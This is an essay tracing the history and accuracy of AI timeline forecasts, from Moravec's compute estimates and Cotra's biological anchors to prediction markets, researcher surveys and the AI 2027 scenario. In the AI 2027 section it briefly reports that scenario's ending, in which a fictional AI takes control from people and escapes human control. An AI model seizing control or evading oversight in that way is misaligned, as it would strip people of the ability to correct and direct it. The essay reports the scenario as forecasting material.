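In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, the roboticist who later gave the keynote at the first Extro conference, was trying to give a computer stereoscopic vision, but the machine was far too slow. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only ideas. Moravec came to believe that AI needed more computing power. To find out how much, he looked for a part of the nervous system whose work computers could already do.

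In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) chose the retina and calculated the computing power needed to match it. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions a second, or one billion, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).

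Moravec then scaled this estimate up to the whole brain. The brain weighs about 1,500 grams and the retina's processing circuitry about 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000, which gives 75 million MIPS. He rounded this to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations a second. In the 1998 paper he compared volumes instead, used a ratio of 100,000, and got the same answer without rounding.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

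The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target computing power. But Moravec thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars to imitate one human being, so he asked when the target computing power would cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the war, then every 18 months, and by the late 1990s about every 12 months. At that pace, the price would fall to $1,000 in the 2020s.

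Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power over the years, and his predicted dates had moved later. In 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a computer in about ten years, but nobody made that effort. By the mid-1980s he had raised the figure to 10¹³, scaling up from the retina by number of neurons, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, which raised the figure to 10¹⁴ but hardly changed the date, because the price of computing had begun to fall faster.

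In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound by supposing that a computer would have to simulate every neuron. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, so reaching the lower bound required a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings. At 12 to 18 months per doubling, that takes six to nine years. The upper bound needs about 16 doublings. Bostrom's published dates are up to two years later than this arithmetic gives.

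| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ |
| Doublings needed from 1997 | about 6 | about 16 |
| Bostrom's dates | 2004 to 2008 | 2015 to 2024 |
| Year a supercomputer got there | 2005 | 2018 |

Other transhumanists criticized this reasoning at the time. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) questioned whether hardware was what held AI back. Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with computers included chess, speech recognition and handwriting recognition. Hanson pointed out that many researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need so much computing power. Those researchers had instead chosen problems where their programs lacked knowledge, and faster machines might do little to help with those.

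Hanson also pointed out the awkward implication that, if computing power sets the pace, funders should sack most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough power for AI in year 20, while ten researchers with $10 million machines would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time, which concedes part of Hanson's point.

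Anders Sandberg thought Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power might be 10 to 100 times too low, because Moravec should have counted neurons. But if computers double in power every year, even a hundredfold error delays the predicted date by less than seven years. Sandberg ended with a list of questions, and one of them, "How much do algorithms matter?", turned out to be more important than the brain's computing power.

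The hardware forecasts were good. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005, and the Summit supercomputer in Tennessee passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, both within the date ranges Bostrom had predicted. Moravec was also roughly right about when a cheap machine would be available. A graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600 does about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, although these are simpler than the general-purpose instructions he had in mind.

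Software progressed more slowly than hardware. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that computers had passed Moravec's figure but AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. In 1997 he had made what he called "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning rules well enough to copy them by about 2012. He had also doubted backpropagation, a method that trains a neural network by tracing its errors back through its connections, because it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train the largest language models, without a map of the cortex. In 2008 Bostrom added that he had meant only to outline a case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability of that below 50%.

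Still, the broader claim that AI was short of computing power has held up better than Hanson's doubts about it. Language models acquire enormous amounts of knowledge by using enormous amounts of computing power. The early estimates mostly left out the computing power needed for training. They addressed how fast a computer must be to run a mind, but a mind has to learn before it is useful. Moravec had partly foreseen this. He expected large computers "at the factory" to do the learning and cheaper robots to receive copies of the result.

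### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, circulated a long draft report that became the standard reference on timelines. She based her forecast on how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a system that could transform the economy, and when somebody would be able to afford them. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, had taken about 10²³ operations to train.

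Nobody knew the first number, so she made several guesses based on biology, which she called "anchors", and weighted them by plausibility. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and differed in whether the system had to learn to plan tasks lasting seconds, hours or years. The largest guess counted all the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms.

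For the second number she used what forecasters call effective compute, the number of operations a developer can afford multiplied by how efficiently the software uses them. If someone finds an algorithm that trains the same model with half the operations, effective compute has doubled even though nobody has bought a chip. At a steady rate of growth, the date follows from a division:

years to go = log₁₀(effective compute required ÷ effective compute affordable now) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

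An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves, and count from 2020.

| Gap to close | Growth per year | Years to go | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 orders of magnitude | 0.33 (about 2.1-fold) | 30 | 2050 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 0.66 (about 4.6-fold) | 15 | 2035 |
| 11 orders of magnitude | 0.33 (about 2.1-fold) | 33 | 2053 |

Doubling the growth term brings the predicted date forward by 15 years, while making the requirement ten times larger delays it by only three. Readers in 2020 argued mostly about the comparisons with worms and brains, but the predicted date depended far more on the growth rate.

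Cotra's central date fell in the early 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that she got most of the hard parts right, including the huge growth in spending on data centres, but that one wrong input threw off the result. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 revision, put the growth of effective compute at about 3.6-fold a year. In 2025 John Crox checked their figures against data from the research group Epoch AI and found growth of 10.7-fold. That is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.56, so the same gap closes in little more than half the time. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

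By these figures, about three-quarters of the shortfall came from algorithms. Cotra had assumed that they would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch measured a tripling each year. Her main source was a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. According to the study, a developer in 2019 could match AlexNet with a forty-fourth of the original computation, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. Cotra cut that rate by more than half, reasoning that researchers can work directly towards a fixed benchmark but could not do so for a transformative system that nobody had yet trained.

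The caution was reasonable, but it made the forecast worse. Even without the cut, the assumed rate of algorithmic progress would have been much too slow. Researchers later found that algorithms improve far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

A few critics had nearly identified the problem. A blogger called Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, and mentioned the algorithm forecast almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had entered key quantities as single values instead of ranges, which made the result look too certain. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates that many forecasters now consider most likely. Yudkowsky rejected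 the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected that if existing techniques would take until the 2050s, someone would invent better ones before then. He was right that the date was too late, but as Alexander notes, the new paradigm he expected has not yet appeared.

A less charitable explanation is that a model with so many adjustable inputs lets its author stop adjusting them when the answer looks respectable. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 and said the change came more from further thought and conversation than from events. This fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it, since she had very little research on algorithmic progress to use in 2020.

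Alexander takes comfort that correcting one or two of the model's inputs produces a sensible date. But "sensible" here means close to what informed people believed in 2026, so if they were wrong, the corrected model is wrong too.

Later forecasters have kept effective compute but dropped the biology. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. They first estimated the compute this would need from the length of software tasks that AI can complete, but admitted that nobody knows what length would be enough. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers, and estimate how quickly that gain doubles. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the gain is 0.5. After three doublings it would be 4, and they would work five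 times as fast. This speed-up can be observed, but someone must still decide how large it has to be to count as full automation. The same group wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

### Idea futures

Hanson wanted a method that did not depend on any one person's model. In a 1990 essay, "Could Gambling Save Science?", he complained that pundits and experts lose very little by being wrong. He proposed that people bet publicly on disputed questions, using contracts he called idea futures. *Extropy* soon printed a version of the proposal.

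A bank takes a dollar and issues two slips of paper in return. One pays a dollar if a machine passes some stated test by 2040, and the other pays a dollar if none does. Exactly one will pay, so the bank takes no risk, and the holder can sell either slip. Suppose the "yes" slip sells for 30 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to make 10 cents on each slip, so he buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% sells. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and observers can read 30 cents as a probability of roughly 30%.

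Someone who wants to bet on an obscure question may find no one to trade with. Hanson later designed an automatic trader, funded by a sponsor, that always offers a price, stated as a probability. In its best-known form, a person who moves the probability from *p* to *q* gains *b* × ln(*q*/*p*) if the answer is yes and loses *b* × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) if it is no, where *b* is a sum the sponsor chooses. Traders expect to do best when they move the probability to exactly what they believe. If *b* is $100, a person who raises the probability from 50% to 80% gains $47 if the answer is yes and loses $92 if it is no. With the same *b*, the sponsor of a question that opens at 50% can lose at most $69, which is in effect what the sponsor pays for the information.

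Hanson set up an early prediction market in 1990 at Project Xanadu, a California software company, where employees used it to bet on cold fusion. In 1994 a group of Canadians opened a web game based on his proposal. The game ran on play money and became the Foresight Exchange. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a market on Middle Eastern politics that Hanson had helped design, after senators denounced it as gambling on terrorism.

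Users of Metaculus, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre and others founded in 2015, state their probabilities directly instead of trading. The site combines these into one forecast and scores each user when the answer is known. Manifold, which opened to the public in 2022 with early support from one of Alexander's grants, returned to play-money trading and lets any user write a question. Both sites have many questions on AGI.

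Betting on AGI is harder than betting on an election, partly because interest distorts the prices of long-term bets. At 4% a year, a dollar that arrives in 25 years is worth about 38 cents today, so a contract with a 50% chance of paying a dollar then should sell for about 19 cents. A careless reader would mistake that price for a 19% probability. Hanson proposed holding the stakes in assets that earn a return.

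Another difficulty is that a winner may be unable to use the winnings. A trader who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 20% chance of killing everyone or making money worthless if it does, should pay only 40 cents for the contract before interest. Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem in a 2017 bet. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. The pessimist therefore has the money while he can still use it. But such a bet works only between people who trust each other to pay, so it is difficult to turn into a market.

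Bettors also need a test that a stranger could apply, but making the criteria that precise can move the question away from what people wanted to know. One long-running Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a type of Turing test, do well on a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could transform office work and still not count because nobody had tested it on the game.

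### Asking the researchers

Katja Grace has spent much of the past decade asking AI researchers for their predictions. She leads AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that MIRI hosted in its early years. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) describes four rounds of her survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 she said the results of the 2024 round were still to come.

Her team surveys every author it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. It asks some when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others, chosen at random, about the "full automation of labour", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what will be feasible, whether or not it is adopted. The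 table gives the years by which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Publication venues | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 researchers also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027.

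The gap between the last two columns is harder to explain. Every occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet in 2023 the researchers put full automation 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats this as a prime example of how wording changes answers. The question about occupations follows others about particular jobs, and perhaps thinking of a surgeon or a lorry driver makes the obstacles more vivid. Whatever the cause, most respondents cannot have had a settled date in mind when they took the survey.

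The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace's team asks some people for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, and asks others how likely the event is within a fixed number of years. The second form tends to produce later dates.

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. To combine these answers, analysts must fit a curve to each respondent's set and then merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. For example, if three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 95%, 20% and 10%, the average is 42% but the median is 20%. AI Impacts uses the average, so its forecast of 2047 is the year at which the average probability reaches one half, and the typical respondent may have given a different date.

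Only 15% of those invited to the 2023 survey took part, and critics have often suspected that people already worried about AI were more likely to reply. Grace answers that this rate is normal for a survey of its size, that the invitation hid the topic, and that her team paid respondents and compared them with those who had not replied. These are good precautions, and more than most surveys of AI researchers take, but they cannot show that publishing papers on AI makes someone good at predicting when advances will happen. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) argue that the task lacks the features that usually make expert judgement reliable. They found no visible difference between the timelines of experts and those of other people.

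Answers to Grace's survey were more consistent on extinction than on dates. In 2023, three versions of a question about the risk from AI all produced medians of 5% or 10%, but respondents gave a probability in much the same form each time. In another survey that year, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when they gave odds of "1 in" some number.

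More recent polls have asked narrower questions. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed four times in five on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, said 2028, and the public said 2037. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, reports that the same panel's median for AGI was 2050. The panel's definition required AI to outdo the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a human.

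Forecasters who answered a 2025 survey, described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, gave a much earlier median date of 2030 for machines better than people at every cognitive task. On paper that is a stricter test than the panel's 90%, so the 20-year gap probably reflects who answered more than the definition. Lee also examines the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, whose last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027". It comes with no definition, so nobody can say what would make it wrong.

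## How accurate have their forecasts been?

In 1995 seven Extropians, among them Eric Drexler and Nick Szabo, estimated when the technologies they most hoped for would arrive, including indefinite life in biological bodies and machines that could consume asteroids and reproduce themselves. Maxwell Tabarrok has since graded their answers. By 2026 people still aged and died much as they did in 1995, and nobody had built a machine that could copy itself out of raw rock. Matthews (2026) wrote *The AI people have been right a lot* to praise forecasters from the same circles, but he cites the Extropians as a case of futurist speculation "going badly wrong".

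They were badly wrong about nanotechnology. *Interesting Pieces of the Future*, a message to the Extropians' list in 1999, projected that staff at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, would suddenly realise how much military power their molecular assembler would give its owner. The staff would realise this about two months before the US government and six months before any other government. A war would follow, and would probably turn the planet's crust into self-copying goop. Nobody has yet built such an assembler.

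Moravec and Bostrom predicted the growth of computing power well, but most early forecasts of when thinking machines would arrive were much too soon. *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous website, lists I. J. Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before 2000, and Moravec's confident prediction in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by about 2010. Professors with no tie to transhumanism did no better. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The site lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so it can't be used to work out how often such people were right.

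### Kurzweil's score, from 94% to 7%

Ray Kurzweil made far more predictions that could be graded. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 and 2019 in well over a hundred short statements, and he later graded the 2009 set himself. According to Wikipedia (2018), he rated 89 of the 108 predictions for 2009 entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would probably come true within a few years. He rated three partly correct and two about ten years early, and said the last had been a joke. Other people who graded his predictions got very different results.

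| Grader | Predictions | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108, for 2009 | Correct, or likely to be within a few years | 94% |
| Kurzweil, later count | 147 | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
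| Luu | Wikipedia's list | Correct in Luu's judgement | 7% |

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, organised the volunteers. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he first checked ten randomly chosen predictions and found five of them true to some extent. He then asked other people to rate all 172 on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, rated the predictions more harshly than the first. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at assessing himself.

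Part of the gap exists because Kurzweil counted forecasts as correct even if they came true a few years late. That is a large error if growth is exponential, as his theory holds. If a technology doubles in power every year, a forecast that is three years early overstates its power by a factor of eight.

The graders also disagreed about what counts as a single prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel in 2009, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list splits this in two, and one volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, for a score of 50%. A grader who treated it as one claim would mark the whole prediction false. Splitting can also lower Kurzweil's score, because if three statements depend on a fourth that is false, all four count as mistakes, while he might have counted them as one. A LessWrong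 reader who required every part of a prediction to be right put his accuracy at 10 to 20%, and thought it would have been higher if each sentence were graded separately.

Graders could interpret vaguely worded predictions in different ways. Kurzweil seems to have counted a technology as common once people could buy it, whereas most volunteers counted it only if they saw it around them. He also had a reason to grade himself generously. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that his businesses depended on his credibility as a forecaster. One was Singularity University, which charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course. Its other co-founder, Peter Diamandis, helped publicise the 86% figure.

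Dan Luu, a programmer who writes long empirical essays, checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, as it stood when Diamandis wrote. The list draws on several books, the earliest from 1990, so the 7% and Armstrong's 42% do not measure the same thing. Luu's more useful finding is that Kurzweil repeatedly rounded numbers up until they fitted an accelerating curve. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so that people would gain time faster than they used it up. The actual rise was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up.

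A forecaster's accuracy percentage also depends on how bold the predictions are. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash predictions. Of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the one Armstrong's volunteers rated truest was that the human underclass would still be an issue. They unanimously judged five predictions false, all about virtual reality or lifelike contact at a distance. Kurzweil did better with software. Automatic transcription and translation became good enough for everyday use only a few years before 2019, and few people in 1999 would have expected that from the systems they had.

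Some readers think Kurzweil predicts the right developments but gets the dates wrong. If he is always ten years early, his description of 2019 should be accurate in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, it should be accurate in 2039. The virtual-reality claims will probably still be wrong in either year.

### Yudkowsky's dates and Legg's

Yudkowsky's early predicted dates were wrong. Until at least 1999 he expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, by 2010 at the latest, and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 the Singularity Institute guessed that its own AI would surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", depending on funding. The institute had a handful of staff and never produced such a system.

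Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, collected these cases in a 2022 post called *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. By then Yudkowsky was saying that humanity would almost certainly not survive AI, and many effective altruists were moving their estimates towards his. Garfinkel argued that they should look at his record first. The post also covers Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for a sudden local takeoff, which has so far held up less well than Hanson's view.

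Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was about twenty when he wrote about nanotechnology and had long since disowned it. That is a fair answer on the dates, though he was 29 when he debated Hanson. The resemblance between his fears about nanotechnology and AI is harder to dismiss. In both, a technology arrives abruptly, one group gets it first, and everyone dies unless that group has prepared. Garfinkel chose his examples to balance a reputation built on successes, so they are no more representative than the successes are. Yudkowsky was early in taking AI seriously, and he was right that Cotra's date in the 2050s was too late. But apart from his bet with Caplan, he has seldom offered dates of his own since 2001, so there is little to check his accuracy against.

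Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has kept repeating one date, 2028. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, as a probability curve with its average at 2028 and its peak at 2025. Legg has said that he formed this view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's book and accepting its argument about the growth of computing power. On 25 November 2026, as Digg reported, he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%. By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the kinds of thinking expected of an ordinary person.

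Kurzweil's belief in exponential growth led him to wrong forecasts about lifespans, but it helped Legg make what may be the best long-range forecast in the field. Legg's forecast hasn't come true yet, and even if it does, one event cannot prove a 50% forecast right. But his date already looks much closer than 2061, the median date given by AI researchers surveyed in 2016. Legg has also spent sixteen years helping to build what he predicted.

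### Forecasting by telling a story

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, tried a different method in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In his essay "What 2026 Looks Like", he predicted the next year, assumed that prediction was right, predicted the year after, and continued to 2026. The result is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a story makes twenty independent claims and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 1%. Kokotajlo accepts this, but thinks that writing out the details exposes gaps in the plot and raises questions nobody has asked. One question it raised for him was how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings.

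In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo goes through the essay with Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*.

| Subject | Kokotajlo in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Training costs above $100 million, and revenue to cover them, in 2023 | Both happened |
| Long reasoning | By 2025 the exciting work is in running models for longer before they answer | Right |
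| Agents | AI that browses and works alone for long periods in 2025, and the age of the AI assistant in 2026 | Right, but developers trained it on coding, maths and web research, not on games |
| Chip controls | A US–China fight over chips in 2024 | It began in 2022 |
| Use | Hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, with no effect on economic growth | Over a billion users, and no large effect on growth |
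| Chip factories | New plants and AI-aided design ease the shortage in 2024 | Nearly all the plants ran late and the shortage grew worse |
| Model size | No substantially bigger models in 2024 | Developers trained some |
| Propaganda | Partisan AIs and censorship split the internet into separate camps by 2026 | Much less than he feared |

This is an impressive list for 2021, and the entry on long reasoning is probably the best. Kokotajlo made these predictions without inside information, by asking what the obvious next step was once a model could predict text well, and then what the step after that was. He thinks he was lucky to get the exact years.

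The grading was friendly and followed no fixed rule. Kokotajlo admitted that his claims about chips were too loose to score. He first said that he had basically missed on propaganda, then that the effect might be as big as he had predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run bot farms do not publish their results. He may be right, but predictions he cannot score himself are little evidence about his skill.

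Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), contained more numbers. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In the bleaker of its two endings, the AI takes control from people. The authors called 2027 their most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not, were somewhat later.

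In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first nine months of their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They measured the pace of real events relative to the scenario, so a development that was predicted to take six months but took twelve would have a pace of 0.5. Across all the quantitative predictions, they put the pace at about 0.65. The scenario's takeoff runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

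Results varied widely between predictions. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the story. Its market value reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on whether one used the forecasters' model or a graph they had published with an error in it. The overall figure also depended on the method of averaging. The forecasters were grading their own work and had an obvious temptation to use a plain average of the 15 predictions, which would have given a higher figure of 75%. They averaged over categories instead because, they said, seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would have counted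 for too much.

AI 2027 also got some descriptions wrong. It puts the fictional company OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project judged that the real leaders were at most two months apart, much as Hanson would have expected.

The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI agents had improved faster than he expected. By July, progress looked more like 75% of the pace in the story. Then METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland,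 Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the story. All of the forecasters now expect that during 2027 some company will have an AI so good at research that the company would rather lose its human researchers than the AI.

This is still a forecast, and METR's estimate is rough. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. So far, only about the first third of the story, which is about better products, money and coding, can be checked against events. Nobody can yet judge the part in which machines become superintelligent and escape control.

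### Who came closest in 2025 and 2026?

Individual successes are easier to judge when compared with other people's answers to the same questions. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict what would happen that year, and 421 did. Most had worked in AI for no more than five years. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. They were close to the community this history is about. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

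| Measure at the end of 2025 | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
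| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The first two starting scores rose to 24% and 72% when OpenAI announced its o3 model, and some respondents answered after that. Even so, the respondents predicted the test results well. They were less accurate about revenue and public concern, expecting half the revenue that the companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. The starting revenue figure they saw was out of date, which partly explains the revenue error. With a correct figure, the faster growth rates they expected would have given about $19 billion, which is still far too low.

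In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and is part of the effective altruism movement, compared forecasts from a wider range of people. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he found that superforecasters and the general public had been the least accurate over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

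AI researchers did somewhat better overall but were far off on mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand of them gave a median date of 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Company leaders, whom critics usually accuse of hype, were only a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd says, what they promised within six months arrived in six to eighteen months.

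Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a great maths problem by the end of 2027. He did better on coding tasks. Most of the panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed four times in five on tasks that take a person three hours, a level it reached in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looks about right. The only forecast of his that may have been too high is for revenue, where his median for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

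He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often forecast a rate midway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores near the bottom of the scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

AI Digest's readers had predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. Months later, with more evidence available, most of the expert panel predicted a lower score for the end of 2026. People with the community's outlook foresaw this progress when forecasters with better credentials did not. But AI Digest found its respondents through social media and its own newsletter, and 18 months of unusually fast progress will make anyone who tends to expect fast progress look accurate.

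### Does a good record on AI justify trust about extinction?

Dylan Matthews thinks their forecasting record deserves some weight. In 2015, as a journalist at Vox, he went to an effective altruism conference expecting to hear about malaria nets and found everyone talking about AI. He wrote an article arguing that a movement able to do great good was becoming absorbed in speculation about a technology that did not exist. In 2026 he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He had assumed that if the danger were serious, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be reacting to it. He now thinks they were worse at looking ahead than he had supposed.

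Matthews retracts less than his title suggests. He says his mistake was to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously, not to reject any particular estimate of its dangers. The people he met in 2015 disagreed about those estimates then and still do. He now trusts the community much more than he did, though he calls this a blunt rule and still doubts that AI will be running robot factories in the desert soon. He also now works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has paid for much of the work he praises, so he is no longer an outside judge, though that doesn't make him wrong.

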